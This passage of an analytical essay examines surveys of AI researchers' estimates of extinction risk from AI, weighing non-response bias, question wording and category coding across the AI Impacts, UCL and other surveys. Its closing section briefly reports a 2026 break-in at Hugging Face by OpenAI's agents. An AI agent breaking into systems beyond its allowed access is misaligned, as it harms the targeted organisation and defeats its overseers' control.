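The better reply is that some endorsers owe the community nothing. Hinton and Bengio made their reputations long before it had any money. The signatories of the 2023 statement also include Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Some of them may have first read about the idea in the community's writings, but by Goldman's reasoning their agreement still counts if they looked hard for flaws in the idea.

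These outsiders signed the 2023 sentence, so they answer the objection for claims 1, 2 and 4, but not for claim 5. Russell's 2023 lecture is the closest an eminent academic has come to supporting that claim. He is only partly an outsider, since he advises MIRI and his Berkeley centre began with Open Philanthropy's money. But he was warning about AI before the grant, so the money can't explain why he started.

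## What do AI researchers say when asked for the probability of disaster?

The best-known surveys of what AI researchers expect come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results are more complicated than the usual news summary, which is that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of human extinction. Surveys, unlike lists of signatories, can also show how many of the people asked gave no answer. In 2023, about 85 per cent of the people Grace invited did not respond.

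### How the surveys work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the 2023 survey. It appeared first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then, in revised form, in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025). The survey team tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI research venues, five conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and had working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15 per cent) responded. The smaller 2022 survey went to a random half of those who had published at two of the conferences in 2021, and 738 people (17 per cent) took part.

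People with strong opinions about AI might be more likely to respond, so the team tried to recruit others too. They offered $50, or an equal donation to charity, for about 16 minutes' work, after a small trial showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. They also announced the survey beforehand and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but recipients could have guessed more from its links to earlier surveys and the names and affiliations of some team members.

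Each participant saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. Where wording might matter, the team wrote several versions and randomly assigned people to them. If two randomly chosen groups give clearly different answers to nearly the same question, the wording is probably responsible. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Random assignment also explains why some questions have only a few hundred answers. Critics have taken these small numbers to mean that most people skipped the extinction questions, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, at least 95 per cent of respondents answered some version of each type of question.

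### What researchers answered in 2023

One question went to everybody. It asked participants to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three more direct questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues give these results:

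| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
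| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is higher than the median in every row because a minority of participants gave large figures. On the general question, about one participant in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 per cent or more.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. Yet participants asked about losing control gave higher probabilities on average than those asked about any route, and the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The effect is modest, but it suggests that many participants had no settled estimate and made up a figure on the spot.

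About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it does now. The question defined that research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, including making systems easier to interpret, so it measures support for something broader than claim 2.

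A critic could quote the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked 671 participants how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 per cent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question didn't specify whose concerns or which risks, and many participants may have been thinking of the general public. A researcher can believe that newspaper readers fear the wrong things and still see a real chance of disaster, so this result is compatible with the finding that 58 per cent of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Quoting either figure without the other misleads the reader.

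Participants were divided over what rate of global AI progress in the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have moved between the surveys, but part of the difference could come from the question, since frontier development is a narrower target than AI progress in general.

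### Seven years of the same median

Most of the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so the surveys also show how opinion has changed:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

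The median answer stayed at 5 per cent between 2022 and 2023, even though the mean chance given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent and the share of people giving it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The median hardly moves here because so many people answer exactly 5 per cent. An unchanged median is therefore weak evidence that opinion hasn't changed, and two groups with the same median may differ a good deal.

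A different team got a lower figure in 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part, and Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. A steady rise in worry can't explain the difference, since AI Impacts had already found 5 per cent in 2016. Zhang had also helped write up the 2016 survey, so the difference isn't simply due to rival camps getting the answers they wanted. When answers cluster on small round numbers, minor differences in sample or questionnaire could easily move the median from 5 to 2 per cent. Claim 3 puts the chance at "at least a few per cent", so a shift of that size determines whether the typical researcher agrees with it.

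The latest full results are also getting old, since they describe what researchers thought in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts wrote in October 2025 that the results of its 2024 survey were coming soon, but it does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026.

### The silent 85 per cent

A survey misleads when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't. Statisticians call this non-response bias. Take the 58 per cent of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and let *s* be the share of the silent 85 per cent who would have done the same. The share among everyone invited is then

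0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × *s*.

The share of all invited researchers who see at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if no non-respondents hold that view, to about 94 per cent, if all of them do. If non-respondents hold it half as often as respondents, 29 per cent of them do, and the total is about 33 per cent. For a majority of everyone invited to hold the view, at least 49 per cent of non-respondents must hold it. The popular claim that *most* AI researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore depends on an assumption about people who never answered.

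A response rate of 15 per cent is normal for a survey of this size, though that doesn't rule out bias. AI Impacts cites an analysis suggesting that surveys sent to over 20,000 people get responses from about 10 per cent, and a later survey from University College London got 4 per cent.

Self-selection can distort answers to this question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version. Before the event, their median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent. A sample of volunteers interested in the subject can evidently produce a figure many times higher than a broad sample of researchers, though differences in wording and date account for some of the gap.

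Sceptics may also decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich turned down an invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". One refusal barely changes a sample of thousands, but it shows how opinion can affect who answers.

### How far Grace's replies narrow the range

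Grace's first reply is that hardly anyone quit when the difficult questions came up. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent finished the survey. AI Impacts considers a pessimistic case in which the 5 per cent who didn't finish were the least worried, and another 5 per cent, again the least worried, skipped the direct question about extinction. The medians would still be 5 per cent. Grace adds that if many researchers had refused the survey because they disliked the subject, more of those who started it should have quit when the subject came up.

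The $50 weakens that second inference, because it gave people who had started the survey a reason to finish even if the questions annoyed them. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, completed the survey and later regretted it. The 2022 results provide a better check, because only 73 per cent of participants finished that year, compared with almost everyone in 2023. If the people who quit in 2022 had mostly been sceptics, those who remained to answer the direct questions about extinction should have been more worried than the 2023 respondents. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. For the version that asks simply about AI advances, the mean was 15.7 per cent in 2022 and 16.2 per cent in 2023.

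People who opened the survey but answered nothing can't change the result much either. There were 492 of them in 2023. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 per cent chance, counting them would lower the share giving it 5 per cent or more from 58 to 49 per cent. The remaining 15,000 or so people never opened the survey, and the invitation was so vague that most of them had little reason to suspect it concerned extinction.

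Grace's other main reply is to the concern that enthusiasts skewed the results. The median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 per cent among people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those people are unlikely to have joined out of passion for the subject. The median is so insensitive, though, that the shares need checking too. About 10 per cent of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them were among the 58 per cent who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, removing them would lower that share only to (0.58 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 53 per cent.

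Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 per cent as common among the respondents, and women 66 per cent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she ignores most emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She had guessed that the survey would attract junior people who get less email.

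Some groups were less likely to answer the survey, but they don't seem to be much less worried. Of the highly cited respondents, 59 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, almost the same as the whole sample. People in industry had the same median as academics. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, but participants who had studied there as undergraduates gave extinction a median probability of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had studied in Europe and North America. The clearest sign of less worry was among people with more than 20 years in their current field, 48 per cent of whom gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

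None of this can shrink the range of 9 to 94 per cent as a matter of logic, since the silent members of each group might still differ from those who spoke. It does make the extremes very hard to believe. We can put rough numbers on the biases that somebody has actually identified. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 per cent of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace doubts the figure is so high. Assume that all of these people would have answered below 5 per cent, and that the rest of the silent resemble the respondents with no particular interest in the subject. The share among everyone invited is then

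0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.53 ≈ 0.49.

About half is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share. A third would still be about 6,000 people, but the share would be that low only if the researchers who didn't respond were much less worried than those who did, for reasons nobody has yet found.

### Funders and the choice of questions

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both care about extinction-level risk, paid for the research. Scientific American reported that some researchers suspected effective altruism had influenced the questions because of AI Impacts' links to the movement. Grace replies that her team has little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the funding also went to the participants, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then deliberately add some.

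Her second point is better than her first. Money may be easy to find because funders like the subject, and they can influence research without pressuring anyone. A funder who worries about extinction will pay for a survey about extinction rather than one about, say, unemployment. Funding can therefore make a topic look more central to a field than it is, even if nobody alters the answers. Tampering with the answers would have been riskier, since the team registered its plan of analysis in advance and released the full questions and anonymised data. They also published the finding that 55 per cent of participants blamed misunderstanding, which a team trying to alarm people might have left out.

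The team's affiliations could still have attracted sympathetic respondents. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and every combination drew a response rate of 8 to 9 per cent before reminders. But she changed other things at the same time and says it wasn't a careful experiment, so this is only weak evidence that the affiliations didn't matter.

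Dietterich objects that some of the questions ask people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that the first row of the 2023 table gives a conditional probability. Someone who answered 5 per cent, but thought there was only an even chance that such machines will ever exist, would put the overall risk from them at 2.5 per cent. However, the three direct questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and the answers to them were at least as high.

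Van Erven objected that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without a mechanism. One version of the question names a general cause, the inability to control advanced AI, and participants asked that version gave higher probabilities. This only partly answers his objection, because it doesn't explain how losing control would lead to everyone's death. The team also asked about eleven traits that some AI systems might have in 2043. The only one that the median participant thought less likely than not was taking actions to attain power, which features in a prominent argument for extinction. So a participant could give extinction a 5 per cent probability while doubting one of the main ways it might happen.

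Mitchell also criticised the choice of conferences, which omitted those devoted to AI ethics. Including them would probably have changed the overall figures little, because they are much smaller than the six venues the team used. But her point does affect what people may claim from the results, because the sample represents authors at six technical venues, and "AI researchers" describes them more loosely.

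### Does "5 per cent" mean 5 per cent?

Few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-20 chance from a one-in-2,000 chance. A researcher who thinks extinction extremely unlikely might write "5" because it looks like a small number. A 2023 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues gives good reason to worry about this. Karger's team asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage.

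AI Impacts gives several replies. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 per cent but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1. Many participants gave 10 per cent or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny probability. Nobody seems to have reproduced the result with the lightning example, and AI researchers handle numbers better than most people do. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other unlikely events in doing so, gave somewhat higher probabilities than the rest.

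Grace and colleagues report that 71 per cent of respondents who had thought a lot about the issue put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. But another table in the same paper gives a median of 5 per cent for those who had thought more, and both figures can't be true of the same group. The 71 per cent is also very hard to reconcile with the 38 per cent for the whole sample, so it is probably a mistake. On the direct questions about extinction, those who had thought more had a median of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little. This may be because people who already feared AI had thought about it more.

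On balance, the replies make it unlikely that most participants meant one in a million, but they don't show that people who wrote "5" would have refused a bet at odds of one in 100. The cluster of answers at exactly 5 per cent suggests that many people used the number to mean something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

It is also unclear which outcome the respondents had in mind, because the direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace considers this one of the survey's real weaknesses. Some participants mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other things. The headline that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates what they said.

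### The 70-year gap

The strangest result is a gap of about 70 years between two forecasts that ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

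The team doesn't know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Participants who got the version about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have imagined whether employers would actually replace people, although they were instructed to consider only whether it would be feasible.

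Any of these explanations would mean that the answers depend heavily on what a question brings to mind. Even the format of the question affects the answers. People who named the year in which tasks would reach a 50 per cent chance gave a date about 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

The answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent across four similar wordings. All four asked for a percentage, and three shared most of their text. Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifted the dates by decades, and nobody has tested a comparably large change on AI researchers in a question about extinction. The lightning experiment made a change of that kind with a different population, and the answers fell sharply.

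### Opinion and risk

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining experts' hunches only turns many baseless numbers into one. Averaging helps when people's errors are independent, but it can't remove an error they share. Her argument is a sound criticism of treating the 5 per cent as a measurement of the danger. Grace and her co-authors warn in their own paper that the participants do not seem to be accurate forecasters.

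But the survey is still evidence of what researchers believe. The 58 per cent who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance were about 1,560 people, all recently published at a leading venue. About 1,000 gave it at least 10 per cent. These counts don't depend on the views of the majority who didn't respond, and they refute the claim that no real AI researcher worries about catastrophe. AI Impacts gives this as a main reason for asking. Grace argues that if nobody who worked in AI were worried, the public would have good grounds for reassurance, so it matters that some are.

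The same data give much less support to the stronger claims. Participants read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. About 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Only about one participant in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 per cent or higher, so few can have thought disaster nearly certain.

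Grace also defends using guesses, because governments that decide whether to hurry or restrain a technology are already betting on the future. She says the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. That is a reason to consult researchers, but it doesn't make their figure precise. Researchers with no method for estimating the danger might have answered 5% whether it was really one in 1,000 or one in five. To the extent that they would, the survey can't help a reader choose between those probabilities. Their reasons might help, but participants could give a probability without defending it.

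## Why do other surveys seem to show that few researchers worry about extinction?

In what may be the largest survey of AI researchers so far, only about 3 per cent named a threat to human existence as their biggest worry about AI. This doesn't refute the median of 5 per cent from AI Impacts, which is a probability rather than a share of researchers. The two surveys also asked different groups different questions.

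### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers to learn whether the public debate, which they think a few powerful voices dominate, represents what researchers believe. The team, based at University College London (UCL), found participants through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before journals accept them. They collected 43,325 papers on AI posted between January 2020 and February 2024, which had 165,226 authors, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 authors. The survey ran for a month from 20 June 2024. The team sent two reminders and did not pay participants.

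This group is wider than the one AI Impacts surveyed. It includes social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it as a tool, although three-quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI. About 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). "Existential risk", the category for fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came sixteenth with 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people. Another 1.4 per cent wrote that nothing worried them.

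O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. They call the 3 per cent figure a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

### Why both figures can be true

A survey that records only each researcher's top worry can't distinguish a group in which everyone sees some chance of extinction from one in which hardly anyone thinks it possible. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, but worry most about misinformation because they see it every day, their median estimate is 5 per cent and none of them names extinction. If three researchers instead think extinction nearly certain and the other 97 think it impossible, the median is zero, but 3 per cent name extinction.

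If asked for their one main worry about the house, most homeowners would probably mention the roof or the damp rather than fire, but they still buy fire insurance.

Other answers in the UCL survey show how much a question about the top worry leaves out. When participants wrote their answer in an empty box, only 1.1 per cent mentioned the data that companies use to train AI, and 4 per cent mentioned privacy. But when they chose from a list of possible harms, the use of data without consent was among the top three. When asked directly about training data, more than 65 per cent wanted some limit, such as a rule that companies must get permission or let creators opt out. The 3 per cent figure for extinction therefore doesn't show that few researchers think extinction is a serious possibility, just as the 1.1 per cent figure doesn't show that few of them care about training data.

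The result is still evidence about researchers' priorities. Someone who multiplies a 5 per cent chance of extinction by the loss of every human life will probably name extinction as the top worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If most researchers with that view reasoned by multiplying, far more than 3 per cent should have named extinction in the UCL survey, even allowing for the different samples. So either they don't weigh dangers this way, or they didn't mean their 5 per cent very literally. Either way, the 5 per cent is weaker support for claim 4, that reducing the risk should be a top global priority.

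A third possibility is that academic caution makes researchers hold back. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, explains that the field went through "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for promising too much. Academics grew wary of predictions and came to prefer rigorous results about the present. Researchers trained in that culture might hesitate to write "human extinction" in an empty box, even an anonymous one. But if this caution were the main reason for the low figure, researchers in industry should have named extinction more often than academics did. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the proportion was about the same in both groups.

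Beliefs about the technology made a bigger difference. Of the participants, 51 per cent thought that AGI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for about 5 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1 per cent of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Some of the people who didn't name extinction are probably unworried because they doubt that AGI will ever exist, not because they think it would be safe.

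### Where the coders drew the lines

The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team categorized each answer. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The percentages in the full list add up to about 137, so the average answer went into roughly 1.4.

Three other categories contain answers that another team might have counted as fears of the same kind:

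| Category | Share of answers | Example the team gives |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | AI taking over, human extinction |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it is aligned with our interests |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI is "the most interesting one" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans eventually losing power as AI becomes more capable and general |

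The last example is close to the "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" that AI Impacts grouped with extinction. The 5 per cent estimate in the AI Impacts survey could therefore include an outcome that the UCL team did not count as existential risk.

The four shares add up to 10.4 per cent, but some answers may appear in more than one category. The share of people who gave at least one such answer is therefore between 4.0 per cent, if the categories overlap as much as possible, and 10.4 per cent, if they don't overlap at all. Other categories overlap only slightly, which suggests a figure near the top of that range. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8 per cent, and O’Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned at least one of them. With a similar overlap, the four categories in the table would cover a little under 10 per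 cent of answers.

That figure is generous, because it includes answers that merely call AGI interesting and answers about alignment that may refer to something like a bank's lending software. But the team merged its four categories about use into one cluster and did not merge those about loss of control, so readers who see "nearly 25 per cent" next to "3 per cent" are comparing a group of categories with a single one.

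Karanam, who did most of the coding, says that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI, and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper gives no measure of how often two coders would have agreed. Some answers are also too vague to classify with confidence. Most people who wrote about misuse did not describe a particular case, so a few could have been thinking of an engineered pandemic. One person in this group, however, wrote that they were "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

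Recoding could roughly triple the figure, then, but about nine researchers in ten would still have named something else.

### Who answered

The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, while AI Impacts has put the same survey's rate at 4 per cent. They are counting different people. Of the 99,516 people invited,

- 7,595 started the survey (7.6 per cent)
- 5,318 completed it (5.3 per cent)
- 4,260 completed it and ticked the consent box, so that the team could analyse their answers (4.3 per cent).

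The 3,718 people who wrote something in the empty box were 3.7 per cent of those invited. About 14 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 completed its survey. Anyone who dismisses the AI Impacts results because 85 per cent of researchers didn't respond should be at least as wary of the UCL results, since about 95 per cent didn't respond to that survey.

It's hard to say which way non-response skewed the UCL figures. The team accepts that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Because they weren't paid, more of them may have had a particular interest in AI's social effects, which could favour answers about jobs or bias but might equally favour answers about extinction. The survey was also available only in English.

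Like AI Impacts, the UCL team came to the subject with its own views. Its members study responsible innovation and urge policymakers to work on social risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". But they also published a result they had not expected, which was that researchers and the public chose the same top three harms. They had predicted that the two groups' opinions would differ markedly.

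### The objection to probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues chose on principle not to ask how likely extinction is. They think such a question treats researchers as experts with privileged access to the future, which nobody has. They also argue that it hides how diverse and uncertain researchers are, and leaves no room to describe a danger in other terms. Scientific American made the related complaint that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the worry.

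This is partly right. AI Impacts chose the outcome, so even participants who had never thought about extinction had to give a number for it. In an open text box, people can raise anything, from energy use to the loss of creative work, and the UCL answers show a wide range of worries that asking only for probabilities of extinction could not have revealed.

But the objection is weaker against the full AI Impacts results than against the headline median. The full distribution shows the disagreement that the median hides, from people who answered zero to the roughly a tenth who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 per cent chance. The UCL question hides a different sort of disagreement, because it puts someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone in the same category as someone who is just slightly more worried about extinction than about bias. It doesn't measure how sure people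 are, either. And a government deciding whether to prepare for a disaster needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is, which a ranking of worries can't provide.

A survey could ask people to write down what worries them about AI, then ask the same people how likely they think extinction is. Asking in that order would keep the word "extinction" from influencing their first answer. The results would show how many of those who write "misinformation" also put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent.

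### Is a catastrophe "plausible"?

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. It asked whether they agreed that it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". It did not ask them to put a number on the risk or name their top worry. Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed or weakly agreed.

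The team wanted to survey the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them (about 5 per cent) took part. Most took part because they had seen the survey advertised, and 37 per cent had heard of it through Twitter. The United States accounted for 58 per cent of respondents but only 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association. The 36 per cent figure also excludes people who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to say. They made up less than 20 per cent of respondents on every question, so between 29 and 36 per cent of all respondents agreed.

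Many respondents disliked the statement. Some would have agreed if it had said something milder than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues infer that 36 per cent understates how many are seriously concerned about harm from AI. That is a fair inference about harm in general, but it doesn't show that more than 36 per cent feared extinction, which is worse than what the statement described. Other respondents said that AI doesn't make decisions at all, because people choose its data, design and use.

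In the AI Impacts survey from the same year, by contrast, 48 per cent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 10 per cent chance. More researchers therefore seem to see a one-in-ten chance of this greater disaster than consider the smaller one in the survey by Michael and colleagues plausible. Several differences could explain this. AI Impacts recruited from general machine learning conferences, told people to assume that machines will one day outdo humans at every task, and set no deadline. Michael and colleagues asked about a disaster this century caused by the machines' own decisions. "Plausible" also has no fixed threshold, and one person might use it for a 1 per cent chance while another would require 20 per cent. These two surveys don't show how much each difference mattered, but the gap is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as *the*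 share of worried researchers.

A broad definition of "catastrophe" can also make survey results sound more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their judgments after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count, and a wave of cyberattacks could do that much damage without killing anyone, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with the 5 per cent figure.

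Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement, and some guesses were badly wrong. On average, respondents expected 47 per cent to agree that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. Like Rob Bensinger's mistaken prediction about his colleagues, this is a reason to distrust researchers' impressions of opinion in their field. Respondents guessed better on whether understanding the potential, benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority. They expected a fairly even split, and 58 per cent agreed that it should. That statement is closer to claim 2 than to any claim about the probability of disaster.

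### Three surveys that asked about something else

Critics can also cite surveys published in 2025 that included no question about extinction. One covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77 per cent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly.

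The first answer is about one route to AGI. It implies a lower chance that anyone will build superintelligence with present methods, and so a lower overall risk, but it doesn't address what would happen if somebody did, which is the subject of claim 5. Researchers who gave this answer could also still think that another method will succeed. The second answer shows that researchers are cautious, but not what they are cautious about. A researcher could choose the safer design out of concern about bias in medical software, for example.

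The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked the public and 1,013 people it described as AI experts how positive they felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, and who should govern AI. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. These answers don't show how likely the experts think disaster is, because people can be optimistic about medicine or the economy while putting the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, and can want regulation even if they put that chance at zero.

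Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists who were corresponding authors on published papers. The response rate was 8 per cent. They used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers about risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, at 40.9 per cent, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 per cent were positive. In a parallel survey of the public, 21.2 per cent were ambivalent and 4.4 per cent positive.

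That result changes how one should understand a reassuring figure from a UCL survey, in which 87 per cent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. That group would include anyone who sees enormous risks and equally enormous benefits, as well as anyone who sees little of either. The figure therefore shows that few researchers think AI is bad on the whole, but not that few think it dangerous.

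### Slowing down and stopping

In November 2026, Sandle reported the newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and presented it as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. His summary doesn't include the pollster, sample size, response rate or exact wording. Those details determine whether the survey shows that unease has spread. The result is important if the pollster invited a random sample of authors and a decent share replied. But a survey circulated among people already interested in AI safety could have come out the same way in 2023. Self-selected groups can differ widely from broad ones, as the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did.

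The phrase "slowing or stopping" also merges two opinions. A total of 55 per cent could be 50 per cent who want to slow down and 5 per cent who want to stop, or the reverse. Many researchers would side with Yudkowsky and Soares only in the second case. Members of the public do distinguish between the two. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll that found Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

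Opinion may well have shifted towards caution, but the survey figures from 2023, 2024 and 2026 can't establish this, because the question changed each time. In 2023, about 35 per cent of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the 2024 UCL survey, four in ten rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent supported it. The 2026 figure was more than half. A person content with the present pace would reject "as quickly as possible", but would not have been among the 35 per cent. The figures also don't show why people want a slower pace.

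### Answers from before 2026

All of these surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The UCL paper is dated March 2026, but its answers come from the summer of 2024. Michael and colleagues finished their survey in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The AI Impacts results are from 2023, and the AAAI, Pew and Bao surveys appeared in 2025.

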